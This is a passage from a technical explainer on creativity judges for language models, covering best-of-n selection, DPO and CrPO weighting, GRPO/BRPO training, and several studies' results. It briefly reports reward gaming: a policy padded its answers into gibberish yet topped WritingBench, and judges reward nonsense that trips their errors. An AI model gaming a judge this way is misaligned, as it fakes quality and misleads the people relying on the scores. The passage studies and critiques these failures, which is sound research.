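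Creative writing may be harder still. If *r* were 0.5, a judge's favourite among 64 stories should beat its least favourite about 97% of the time. The LitBench judge's favourites won only 56.4% of the comparisons, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.05. Even allowing for similar stories and differences in taste, an *r* of 0.5 looks optimistic for a judge choosing between fluent stories by the same model.

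### How far selection moves the output

Selection changes what users see without changing the policy. We can measure the change in outputs with KL divergence, as we would for a trained policy.

Let *u* be a draft's rank, meaning the share of the policy's drafts that the judge would score lower. An ordinary draft is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1. The winner ranks below *u* only if all *n* drafts do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. The winner's density is therefore *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹. Because the ordinary density is 1, the KL divergence is the average of log(*n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹) over winners:

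KL = log *n* + (*n* − 1) × (average of log *u*)

For winners, the average of log *u* is −1/*n*, which gives

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This comes to 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for 4 drafts, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. The derivation assumes that drafts never tie or repeat, and the true figure is lower when they do. Choosing the best of *n* drafts also can't produce any text more than *n* times as often as the policy writes it, while training has no such built-in limit.

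In the earlier metaphor example, the policy wrote about the librarian 10% of the time and the purple seventeen another 10%. Best-of-4 selection would show users the librarian 34% of the time and the purple seventeen 25% of the time. Selection makes the purple seventeen more common too because the judge mistakenly scores it above both clichés, so it is selected whenever it is among the drafts and the librarian isn't. With 16 drafts, the librarian's share rises to 81% and the purple seventeen's falls to 16%. The extra drafts help here only because the judge scores the best metaphor above the nonsense.

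### When more drafts make things worse

According to the formula, more drafts always help if *r* is positive. This relies on the normal assumption, which implies that the judge's errors are no worse among the highest-scoring drafts than among the rest. A real judge may have a weakness that only a few drafts trigger. Those drafts get extreme scores because of the error, and a larger sample is more likely to include one.

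Suppose that one draft in 50 gets the top score regardless of its quality, that such drafts are average on human scores, and that *r* is 0.5 for the rest. The chance that a sample contains at least one of them is 8% with 4 drafts, 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. The expected gain is then 0.47 standard deviations for 4 drafts, 0.64 for 16 and 0.32 for 64. Generating 64 drafts would take four times as much computation as generating 16 and give half the gain. The gain would be even smaller if these high-scoring drafts were below average, as nonsense usually is.

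Choosing the best of several drafts can open a gap between a judge's verdicts and actual quality, even without any training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found such a gap with best-of-16 selection on programming problems, where unit tests show whether a solution works. No such tests exist for metaphors, so a developer would have to ask people or an independent judge to detect the problem.

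### Do people prefer the selected text?

In the Creative Beam Search study, the selected answer won 58% of the students' comparisons, counting each "too similar" verdict as half a win for each side. The formula gives the same win rate for four drafts and a judge with *r* of about 0.3.

The comparison is rough because the candidates were not independent samples. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that the search penalizes shared words only when they appear at the same position, so two nearly identical answers can avoid the penalty if one starts with an extra space. This may explain some of the "too similar" verdicts.

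A larger gain comes from a study of writing quality rather than creativity. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a judge on paragraphs written by language models and then edited by professional writers. Each of the 1,282 examples contains a draft and its edited version, both scored from 1 to 10. These pairs give a clearer training signal than pairs of unrelated texts, because the two versions usually tell the same story and differ mainly in what the editor fixed. The judge learned both to predict the scores and to pick the better version.

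They also trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to edit in the same way. The editing model lists weak phrases, proposes a replacement for each, and makes the changes. It wrote 20 revisions of each of 100 first drafts in fiction, non-fiction and marketing. The program discarded any revision that the judge scored below the first draft and kept the highest-scoring one that remained.

Nine writers recruited through leading creative-writing programmes then ranked three versions of each text, with three writers ranking each set.

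| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Revision with the highest score | 1.58 |
| Random revision | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

The random revision is a control that separates the benefit of editing from the benefit of choosing. Editing alone improved the average rank by 0.17, and choosing the best revision improved it by another 0.51. The judge may have contributed more than 0.51, since the random revisions came only from revisions it had already scored at least as high as the first draft.

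According to the abstract of *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, the writers preferred the selected text 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the judge's scores differed by more than one point. The introduction describes the same figures as agreement between the judge and the writers. If the introduction is right, the figures may also include comparisons between a first draft and a random revision.

An individual writer was more likely to agree with the judge when the gap between two versions' scores was larger. Agreement was only 55% when the gap was half a point or less, but 80% when it was above three points. A developer could therefore keep the first draft, or ask a person, whenever the best revision scores only slightly higher.

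In one of the published examples, the narrator gives his father his first novel. The first draft scored 3.30 and the selected revision 6.84. The revision is shorter and drops phrases like "an embrace that spoke volumes", but the plot is the same. It is probably better but not much more original. Other readers may not agree with the nine writers, since the judge did no better than chance (51%) at predicting the choices of ordinary users on a public chatbot-comparison site.

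### Results from 2026

Two recent experiments used newer models and had another model grade the results. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran knockout tournaments among eight responses to each creative-writing prompt. GLM-4.5-Air wrote the responses, and three versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge picked the winners. All three had trained on general preference data rather than creativity ratings. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared each winner with the benchmark's reference answer.

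The version of the judge that learned only from whether its verdicts were correct selected responses that won 55.6% of these comparisons. Responses selected by two versions that learned from annotators' written reasons won 61.2% and 63.2%. Changing the judge's training therefore raised the win rate by up to 7.6 percentage points, with the same writer and the same number of drafts. Hong and colleagues don't report how often an unselected response won, so we can't tell from this experiment how much selection itself helped.

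*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes that baseline, though for open-ended questions in general. A fixed policy wrote between 4 and 40 responses to each question, one of two smaller models selected a response, and GPT-OSS-120B graded it. The average gain over a single response was 7.8 points with 4 responses and 17.2 points with 40. This 2.2-fold increase is close to the 2.1-fold increase the formula predicts, so the gain showed no sign of levelling off early or reversing. However, one of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, belongs to the same model family as the grader. If the two share a weakness, the grader would have rewarded the judge's mistakes.

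### Giving the scores back to the writer

The judge can only choose from the drafts the policy writes. If all 50 rely on the same idea, even a perfect judge has to pick a version of it. An alternative is to show the policy its earlier drafts with their scores and ask it to write a better one. Like selection, this doesn't change the policy's weights, but the later drafts can differ from anything it would have written without that feedback.

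Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested this on 100 creative-writing prompts. Each prompt contained four unrelated sentences, and the task was to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of the sentences. GPT-4.1 wrote a passage and then, with a different prompt, scored its coherence from 1 to 10. The prompt for each new attempt included all the previous passages and scores. The instructions alternated between writing something completely different and aiming for a higher score.

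The researchers compared the last of 50 attempts made with feedback to the passage that the same judge scored highest out of 50 independent ones. The passage written with feedback had a 93.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison that adjusts for length.

The best-of-50 baseline behind this result was probably weak. The judge compared every passage with one fixed paragraph about a peaceful morning and gave only whole-number scores, so many of the 50 passages must have tied, leaving the judge little basis for choosing between them. The feedback method also won less often (78.4% of the time) against a single passage that GPT-4.1 wrote after reasoning at length than against the best of 50. That single passage may therefore have been better than the judge's pick from 50 ordinary ones.

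GPT-4.1 also both wrote and judged the passages. Models may favour writing from their own family. *LLM Review* (2026) suggests this may be why a judge gave its highest scores to GPT-4o's stories, even though they were less novel by rule-based measures. Here, a general preference for its own style wouldn't explain the difference, because GPT-4.1 wrote the passages for both methods. A greater concern is that GPT-4.1 may miss the same faults when judging as when writing, in which case 50 rounds of feedback would leave them in place. No people graded the passages, and the feedback rewarded coherence rather than creativity.

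In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own draft in words and rewrites it. The feedback method also beat Self-Refine 86.3% of the time with GPT-4.1, but only about 54% of the time with Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Maverick. With Phi-4, Self-Refine won 52% of the time.

Song and colleagues also ran a test in which the judge could not be wrong. They gave GPT-4.1 mini only the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended, asked it to write the abstracts, and scored each attempt by its overlap with the real abstract. The best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44, while 200 rounds of feedback reached 0.59. Creative writing has no hidden correct text to recover, but the test shows that feedback can lead to a better result than the best of even a thousand independent drafts.

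For the same number of attempts, the method with feedback also takes more computation and can take longer. Fifty independent drafts can run at the same time. With feedback, each attempt has to wait for the one before it, and the model has to process everything so far again. By the fiftieth attempt, it has processed 1,225 earlier passages, counting each one every time it appears in a prompt.

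## How are a judge's preferences turned into training pairs?

Feedback in a prompt improves one answer but doesn't carry over to the next request. Lasting improvement requires changing the model's weights. The simplest way to do this with a judge's verdicts is to turn them into preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO).

In the earlier example, the judge scored the four metaphors 2 (fog), 2 (thief), 5 (librarian) and 3 (purple seventeen). Four drafts make six possible pairs, and dropping the tie between the clichés leaves five. In two of these, the purple seventeen scores higher than a cliché, so training on them would teach the policy to write nonsense. Keeping only pairs with a gap of at least two points removes both bad pairs and leaves the three in which the librarian scores higher. This filter works here because the judge's mistakes have small margins, but it would keep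 any pair in which the judge scored the worse metaphor at least two points higher.

Cao and colleagues argue that direct comparisons give more reliable pairs than scores do. In a pilot, three annotators rated 50 groups of five responses. They put the responses in similar orders, but their scores differed by up to 1.02 points. This difference is a problem if different people score the two responses in a pair, but it matters less if one judge, however harsh, scores both.

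### The DPO loss

Training lowers a number called the loss. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, build their method on the standard DPO loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*(chosen) / *p*₀(chosen)) − log(*p*(rejected) / *p*₀(rejected))])

Here *p* is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, and *p*₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. The first logarithm is positive if training has made the chosen answer more likely, and the second is the same measure for the rejected answer. The loss depends on the difference between the two logarithms. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) turns that difference into a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the predicted chance that the chosen answer wins.

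The formula combines two that have already appeared. One is the Bradley–Terry model, where the difference between two rewards sets the chance of winning. The other is the quantity that Jaques and colleagues maximised, average reward ÷ *c* − KL divergence. The policy that maximises it gives each answer a probability proportional to *p*₀ × exp(reward/*c*). Rearranging gives

reward = *c* × log(*p*/*p*₀) + a constant

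The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss, with β in place of *c*. DPO needs no separate reward model because the policy's own probabilities imply a reward for every answer.

Suppose the librarian is the chosen answer and the thief is the rejected one. The second row below uses the "partly shifted" policy from the earlier table.

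| Policy | Librarian | Thief | Difference in logs | Loss if β = 0.1 | Loss if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 40% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Partly shifted | 50% | 20% | 2.30 | 0.585 | 0.095 |
| Both less likely | 5% | 2% | 2.30 | 0.585 | 0.095 |

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.693. In the second row, the librarian has become five times as likely and the thief half as likely, a tenfold change in their relative odds. With β = 1, the predicted chance is 91%, so more training on this pair can lower the loss only slightly. With β = 0.1, the predicted chance is only 56%, and reaching 91% would take a ten-billion-fold change in the relative odds.

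A small β therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point before the loss levels off. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so making each token in a 300-token story about 8% more likely makes the whole story about ten billion times more likely. A one-line metaphor has far fewer tokens, so each would have to change much more to reach the same factor.

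The third row shows a weakness of DPO. The librarian is half as likely as before, but the thief's probability has fallen even more, so the loss is the same as in the second row. The other 93% of the probability is now on the fog and the purple seventeen, which are not in the pair. DPO guarantees only that the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so the choice of rejected answers matters a great deal.

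### Letting CrEval pick the rejected answers

Cao and colleagues tested this with CrEval by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 10,000 samples from CreataSet, the judge's training data. Every DPO version used the dataset's original response as the chosen answer, and the versions differed only in their rejected answers.

For a CreataSet prompt about what humanity's final question will be, the original response is "What does this button do?" Smaller models' responses include "Can't answer", "What is the meaning of life?" and "Have we ever truly understood love?" Plain DPO uses one of these, picked at random, as the rejected response. A version with mismatched negatives instead uses a response to an unrelated prompt.

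For the judge-guided versions, the researchers ranked the candidates by the points they earned in CrEval's pairwise comparisons. The candidate with the fewest points was an "easy" rejection, presumably "Can't answer" in this case. The one with the most was a "hard" rejection, because it was closest in quality to the original response. One version used only easy rejections, and another used 70% easy and 30% hard. The researchers also trained a version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the original responses alone.

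Each trained model then answered the test prompts, and CrEval itself, GPT-4o, and a panel of three people each compared its answers with those of GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Training method | People | CrEval | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.8% | 40.3% | 38.4% |
| DPO, mismatched negatives | 40.7% | 40.9% | 45.3% |
| DPO, random candidates | 52.2% | 61.4% | 55.0% |
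| DPO, all easy | 56.2% | 66.3% | 60.9% |
| DPO, 70% easy and 30% hard | 58.8% | 68.8% | 62.1% |

All three graders ranked the five methods in the same order, but their estimates of the improvement differ more. CrEval's win rates for the last three methods are 9 to 10 points higher than the human panel's, while GPT-4o's are 3 to 5 points higher. GPT-4o also declared more ties. If a tie counts as half a win, its score for the all-easy version is slightly higher than its score for the mixture, 64.9% to 63.7%.

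Mismatched negatives helped only a little, probably because a chat model already knows not to answer a different question. Training on these pairs teaches the model to stay on topic, but it needs to learn the difference between an ordinary answer and a creative one.

### How much did the judge contribute?

When people judged the outputs, the win rate rose by 23 points between SFT and the best version of DPO. Plain DPO, which didn't use the judge, accounts for 16 of those points, and using CrEval to choose the rejected answers added 6.7.

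That smaller gain of 6.7 points is probably real, but the 2.7-point advantage of the mixture over all-easy rejections could easily be chance. The percentages are consistent with 1,200 human verdicts, three for each of 400 test prompts. With that many verdicts, the standard error for the difference between two methods would be roughly 2 points if the three people judged independently and 3.5 if they always agreed.

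The gain from the judge's choices was 7.4 points when measured by CrEval and almost as large when people judged the outputs. This is also reassuring, because if the policy had merely learned CrEval's quirks, we would expect CrEval's measure to show a much larger gain. CrEval already rated plain DPO 9 points higher than people did, even though it had picked none of the training pairs for plain DPO. This is probably because CrEval and the policy were both trained to prefer CreataSet's original responses to the synthetic ones.

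Picking rejected responses from a smaller model, without running a judge, might have worked as well. CrEval learned from labels that assumed a 14-billion-parameter model writes more creatively than a 2-billion-parameter one, so its easy rejections may mostly be the smaller model's responses. Cao and colleagues' comparison shows that better-chosen rejections help, but it doesn't include this option, so it doesn't show that choosing them requires a trained creativity judge.

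The researchers filtered the chosen answers by having GPT-4o-mini rate the original responses for creativity from 1 to 6 and keeping only those that scored above 4. About a quarter of the collection came from a general instruction dataset, for which GPT-4o wrote more creative answers. So the policy learned partly from human writers and partly from a larger model.

The comparison of the five methods doesn't include the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The SFT model lost to GPT-4o-mini in 62% of human comparisons, but without the original model's results we can't tell whether imitation improved its writing or made it worse. GPT-4o-mini is also a weak opponent by current standards, so a 59% win rate against it is useful for comparing the methods but is a poor measure of how good the writing was.

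The win rate rose slightly as the share of hard rejections increased to 30%, then fell quickly, and using only hard rejections gave the worst result of all the mixtures. Judging from the formula, this may be because DPO lowers the probability of the judge's favourite candidate even when it is nearly as creative as the original, or more so. In the metaphor example, the librarian would be a hard rejection. Cao and colleagues measured these win rates with CrEval and GPT-4o as graders, and the best ratio may well be different for another judge or set of candidates.

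### Weighting pairs instead of choosing them

A judge can also influence how strongly the policy learns from each pair. Ordinary DPO counts every pair equally, even if the chosen answer is only a dull one that beat something duller. Ismayilzada and colleagues address this in their method, CrPO, by multiplying the loss for each pair by a creativity weight:

CrPO loss = (λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × novelty + λ₃ × surprise + λ₄ × quality) × DPO loss

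The four scores describe the chosen answer, and the researchers rescale each to between 0 and 1. The λ values set how much weight each score gets. If only surprise has a nonzero λ, a pair whose chosen answer scores 0.9 for surprise counts three times as much in training as one whose chosen answer scores 0.3.

| Score | How CrPO calculates it |
|---|---|
| Diversity | Average distance in meaning between the answer and the other chosen answers to the same prompt |
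| Novelty | Absolute difference between the answer's divergent semantic integration (DSI) and that of the chosen answers to the same prompt |
| Surprise | Perplexity of the answer, given the prompt, according to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 |
| Quality | Score from Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model for general preferences |

CrPO measures novelty as the absolute difference from the norm, so a text that keeps returning to the same idea can score as high as one that combines distant ideas.

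Adding the scores also lets a high score make up for a low one. With every λ set to 1, an answer that scores 1 for diversity, novelty and surprise but 0 for quality gets a weight of 3, while an answer that scores 0.7 on all four gets 2.8. This conflicts with Huang and Rust's requirement that a creative work meet every criterion. The problem is limited in CrPO because people's ratings, not the weights, determine which answer is chosen.

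### The MuCE data

Those ratings come from MuCE, a collection of more than 200,000 human responses and ratings from over 30 psychological tests of creativity. The researchers gathered the data from colleagues who study human creativity and from an open repository, and 43% of it had never been public. The English tasks include inventing metaphors, finding unusual uses for objects, proposing hypotheses and completing sentences.

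Between 2 and 75 people rated each response. Ismayilzada and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how informative each rater was, dropped the uninformative ones, and combined the remaining ratings into a score from 10 to 50. For training, they kept only responses on which the raters fully agreed. This makes the labels cleaner, but it probably removes some responses that divide readers, which may include some of the most original ones.

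The English part yielded 5,275 examples for SFT and 42,058 preference pairs, in which the higher-rated response is the chosen answer. These labels are closer to creativity than most in this field because trained raters scored creativity itself, not general appeal, and the automated scores only adjust the emphasis.

### Is perplexity a sound measure of surprise?

Perplexity did badly as a judge on its own, but CrPO uses it in a more defensible way. CrPO scores only answers that people already rated above an alternative, which should remove most of the purple prose. It also takes the prompt into account, which avoids some of the problems that Nik Khah and Bahreini found with very short texts.

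Even so, an answer can be improbable without being creative. People taking psychological tests make typing errors and use slang, and a chat model such as Gemma may assign low probability to both. A high surprise score may then mean little more than that the answer doesn't sound like a chatbot. Training a policy to favor such answers might make its writing fresher, but that isn't what Boden meant by surprise. The score also ignores the rejected answer, so a pair can get a high weight even when the rejected answer was more surprising.

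Rescaling perplexities can also give one strange answer nearly all the weight. Suppose four chosen answers have perplexities of 8, 10, 12 and 490. If we rescale them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, the middle two become 0.004 and 0.008. Taking logarithms first would help somewhat, raising the middle two to 0.05 and 0.10.

The published formula for surprise raises 2 to the power of the text's total negative log-likelihood, without dividing by the number of tokens. With base-2 logarithms, ten tokens that each have a probability of one in eight would score about a billion, and twenty would score a billion times more. Ordinary perplexity is 8 in both cases. The researchers call their score perplexity, so they probably did divide by length, but anyone who copies the formula as printed would mostly reward long answers.

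### What CrPO achieved

Ismayilzada and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion parameters), first with SFT and then with several versions of CrPO. In the automatic tests, each model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Some of the prompts came from two types of task that were absent from training, poems and sentence completion.

Each version of CrPO that targeted a single property scored highest on that property, with little loss of quality. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored well on quality but lower on novelty, diversity and surprise. These results are weaker evidence than they may appear, because the formulas that graded novelty, diversity and surprise had also weighted the training pairs. The quality grader was a different reward model from the one used in training, but it had learned from the same MuCE preferences as the policies.

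Plain DPO on the MuCE pairs did better than the commercial models on these measures, and most versions of CrPO did better still. These results resemble those of the CrEval experiment in that much of the benefit comes from good chosen answers, and the automated scores add to it.

The researchers also varied the λ values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5. For most properties, 0.5 gave the largest gain, and higher values added little or did slight harm. The formula may explain this. If only one λ is above zero, doubling it doubles the loss for every pair and leaves their relative importance unchanged. This is much like changing the size of the training steps, so there is no reason to expect it to make the policy more novel or surprising.

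In a smaller test, people saw two sentence completions, one from a CrPO model and one from a baseline, and picked the more creative one. They didn't know that the texts were machine-written. The CrPO version weighted by novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four baselines (SFT, plain DPO, untrained Llama and GPT-4o), with an especially wide lead over untrained Llama. Adding the quality score made the results slightly worse.

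The human study is the most relevant evidence for CrPO because people did the grading and were asked about creativity, but it is small. It had 320 comparisons on four prompts, covering five versions of CrPO and four baselines, or about 16 comparisons per pairing. If two models were equally good, a given one would still win at least 11 of 16 comparisons about 10% of the time. The large differences are therefore more believable than the small ones, which include the apparent harm from adding the quality score.

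The researchers last tested the models on NoveltyBench, an outside benchmark, using 100 prompts that covered creative writing, factual knowledge, random choices and matters of opinion. The CrPO models had the highest novelty scores recorded at the time. On quality, the SFT model beat the untrained and commercial models by a large margin and the CrPO models by a smaller one. The same SFT model had come last for quality on the MuCE test. The two tests used different prompts and graders, but a reversal this large suggests that they also measured different things as "quality", so any claim that CrPO preserves quality depends on which test we use.

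Ismayilzada and colleagues also observed informally that CrPO models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic responses, even when the prompt didn't ask for them. MuCE includes tests of malevolent creativity, in which people think up inventive ways to do harm, and raters gave the more inventive answers higher scores. Preference pairs made from these answers may be part of the cause, although the researchers did not trace the behaviour to particular data. Because of this risk, they favour giving the models and data only to people who sign a licence agreement.

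## How does reinforcement learning against a creativity judge work?

In reinforcement learning, the judge scores new drafts as the policy changes, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of drafts. The policy can therefore find and learn to repeat good answers that were in no dataset, as well as poor answers that the judge scores too highly.

### One step of GRPO

GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. For example, if a judge scores from 0 to 1 and the policy writes four answers that get 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the training program subtracts 0.45 from each reward and divides by 0.218.

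| Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.25 | −1.15 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 1.61 |

Training then makes the last answer more likely, the first one less likely and the middle two slightly less likely.

Subtracting the mean adjusts for the prompt. A reward of 0.4 would be good if most answers got 0.2, but here it is slightly below average. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO doesn't need one. Dividing by the standard deviation adjusts for the judge's scale, so a judge that halved every score would produce the same advantages.

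In the version of GRPO that Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, set out, training maximises the average of this quantity over the tokens in the answers:

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage) − β × KL divergence

The ratio is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. Clipping keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token in the best answer had a probability of 10%, raising it to 12% increases the first term from 1.61 to 1.93. Raising it further leaves the term at 1.93, which limits how much the policy can change before it generates new answers. The KL term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, as it did in Jaques and colleagues' melody network, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

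Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the best answer has a striking image followed by a weak ending, training makes both more likely. The weak ending becomes less likely only if similar endings appear in answers that score badly.

### Noise and ties

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a trivial difference in scores into a large advantage. Suppose four answers are equally good, but the judge scores them 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. The last one gets an advantage of 1.73, more than the answer that scored 0.8 in the earlier group. Training would push towards it at least as hard, even though it scored only 0.01 higher than the others.

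Random errors like this mostly cancel out over many groups, so they mainly slow training. A consistent error, such as a slight preference for longer answers, doesn't cancel out because it affects every group in the same way.

Ties cause the opposite problem. If all four answers score 0.4, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. This can happen often, since GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs in Landesberg's test.

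Ties become more common as a policy improves against a judge that scores answers only as pass or fail. If 95% of answers pass and each group has eight answers, all eight pass in about 66% of groups. A common remedy, dynamic sampling, discards groups whose answers all get the same score and draws more prompts until the batch is full. Here, the policy would have to generate about three times as many answers to fill each batch.

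Most of the remaining groups would contain seven passes and one failure. The failure gets an advantage of −2.65, and each pass gets only 0.38. If the judge mistakenly failed a good answer, perhaps for being unusual, training would push the model strongly away from it.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

GRPO needs a numerical score for each answer. A pairwise judge could provide these scores by comparing every pair of answers, but that takes 120 comparisons for a group of 16. Jia and colleagues at Alibaba devised bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO), which uses fewer comparisons.

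The program picks one answer from the group at random as a temporary reference, and the judge compares the others with it. An answer gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise. These scores serve as advantages without subtracting a mean, because the reference comes from the same policy and the other answers should beat it about half the time.

The reference also improves as the policy does. The researchers considered using a strong answer from an earlier round instead, but the policy would soon have produced better ones.

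The judge scored the four metaphors from the earlier example 2 (fog), 2 (thief), 5 (librarian) and 3 (purple seventeen). Their rewards depend on which one is chosen as the reference. The reference can't score higher than itself, so it also gets −1.

| Reference | Fog | Thief | Librarian | Seventeen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Thief | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Librarian | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
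| Seventeen | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

If the reference is a cliché, the librarian and the purple seventeen both beat it and get the same reward, even though the judge rates the librarian much higher. Over many groups, the librarian still gets a higher average reward because it beats every other metaphor, but any one group gives a cruder signal than the original scores.

When the librarian is the reference, every answer gets −1, so the rewards don't distinguish between the answers. Jia and colleagues discard lopsided groups like this. With 16 answers, they drop a prompt if at least 13 of the rewards are the same. This could waste many answers when the judge is good. If the judge ranked the answers perfectly consistently, the program would discard every group whose reference was among the best four or the worst three, or about 44% of them.

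### Judges that explain their verdicts

The Writing-Zero judge reads a prompt and two answers, writes principles suited to them, criticises both answers, and then scores each from 0 to 10. For the judge's initial training, Jia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet analyse 1,000 pairs of texts in both orders. Claude gave the higher score to whichever text came first about 60% of the time. The researchers kept the 500 pairs on which Claude chose correctly in both orders, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its analyses.

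The researchers then trained the judge itself with GRPO, giving it +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. If the judge's scores for the two answers differed by less than two points, a correct verdict received proportionally less, so a half-point gap received 0.25. This encouraged the judge to separate answers that looked similar. Late in training, the group of verdicts on each pair was all right or all wrong for more than 95% of pairs. Dynamic sampling discarded these groups, and training became so slow that they stopped it early.

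*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar judge that a second Alibaba team built for a story-writing system called RLCS (Reinforcement Learning for Creative Storytelling). Professional screenwriters first compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasoning, and about 1,400 pairs passed the same check for correct verdicts in both orders. The remaining pairs went into the GRPO stage, along with others on which several large models had agreed.

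Both teams compared their judge with a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number without explanation, and with general-purpose chat models.

| Test | Reasoning judge | Scalar reward model | Best chat model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-Zero: 1,036 creative and workplace writing pairs | 57.5% | 64.7% | 53.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| RLCS: 500 story pairs | 68.3% | 54.1% | 62.0% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |

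The two comparisons differ on whether reasoning helps, perhaps because the judges had different amounts of training data. The Writing-Zero scalar model was trained on 200,000 pairs and the reasoning judge on about 10,000. In LitBench, where both kinds of judge were trained on nearly 44,000 pairs, the one without reasoning was also more accurate. The RLCS judges had far fewer human labels, and reasoning may help most when labels are scarce. Reasoning also let the RLCS judge learn from Gemini's analyses, which a model that outputs only a number can't imitate.

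Li and colleagues' judge learned to judge story quality in general, not just creativity, because the screenwriters based their choices on criteria such as coherence, consistent characters and dramatic impact. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the 68.3% as agreement with "human creativity judgments". The data for Writing-Zero also reflect general preferences about writing.

### Keeping training stable

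Training against a judge can be erratic, with large swings in reward or a policy that settles too early on one kind of answer. Li and colleagues' main countermeasure is to weight each reward by how confident the model was. They measure this with entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. In the judge's own training, the weighted rewards are:

| Model's confidence | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
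|---|---|---|
| High | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Low | +1.5 | −1.0 |

The weights are meant to correct confident mistakes and reinforce lucky guesses, with less emphasis on verdicts the model already gets right with confidence. But they can also make correct, confident reasoning less likely. Suppose all eight verdicts in a group are correct, four of them confident and four uncertain. Ordinary GRPO would give all eight an advantage of zero. With these weights, the average reward is 1, so the confident verdicts get an advantage of −0.5 and the uncertain ones get +0.5. This may be part of the reason the judge's entropy kept rising during training, a rise the researchers regard as useful exploration.

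They also applied the weighting to the story-writing policy, although no story is simply right or wrong. Presumably a story counted as correct if it beat the reference, since RLCS turns comparisons into rewards in almost the same way as BRPO. Human annotators preferred the policy trained with the weights to one trained without them 58.9% of the time.

The program also kept training the policy to imitate excerpts from published novels. This should help keep its prose from drifting too far from human writing, whatever the judge rewards.

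### Did people prefer the results?

Jia and colleagues trained two policies. Writing-Zero started from a raw Qwen3-32B model without SFT. Writing-R1 started from an in-house SFT model that could already follow instructions and reason before answering.

The researchers tested Writing-Zero on 211 of the company's own prompts, using a separate reward model as the reference judge. Its score rose from 1.23 to 3.84, above the SFT model's 3.31. On WritingBench, a public test in which a language model scores answers out of 10, its score rose from 6.89 to 8.29 but stayed below the SFT model's 8.56. The in-house result is probably more informative, because the highest WritingBench score, 8.87, went to a policy that had started producing gibberish. That policy had trained against the scalar reward model and padded its answers far more than Writing-Zero did.

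Human graders compared Writing-R1, but not Writing-Zero, with other models. Annotators also compared the RLCS policy with three alternatives on 300 new prompts. The policy started as a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra training on stories, and its task was to continue a story from an outline, character profiles and the plot so far.

| Trained policy | Compared with | Better | Same | Worse |
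|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-R1 | Its SFT starting model | 28% | 64% | 8% |
| Writing-R1 | The same model trained against a scalar reward model | 17% | 72% | 11% |
| RLCS | Its SFT starting model | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| RLCS | The same model trained against a scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| RLCS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

In both projects, people clearly preferred the trained policy to the model it started from. For Writing-R1, people saw no difference in nearly two thirds of the comparisons, so the improvement affected a minority of answers. RLCS had far fewer ties, but this doesn't show that its gain was larger, because the two studies used different tasks and instructions to graders.

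Writing-R1's results give weaker support for using a reasoning judge over a scalar one. Writing-R1 won 28 comparisons and lost 18, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five if the two policies were equally good. RLCS won by a wide margin, but the policy it beat was trained against a scalar judge that was right only 54.1% of the time. That result shows that training against an inaccurate judge works poorly, but it leaves open whether written reasoning has a further benefit when two judges are equally accurate.

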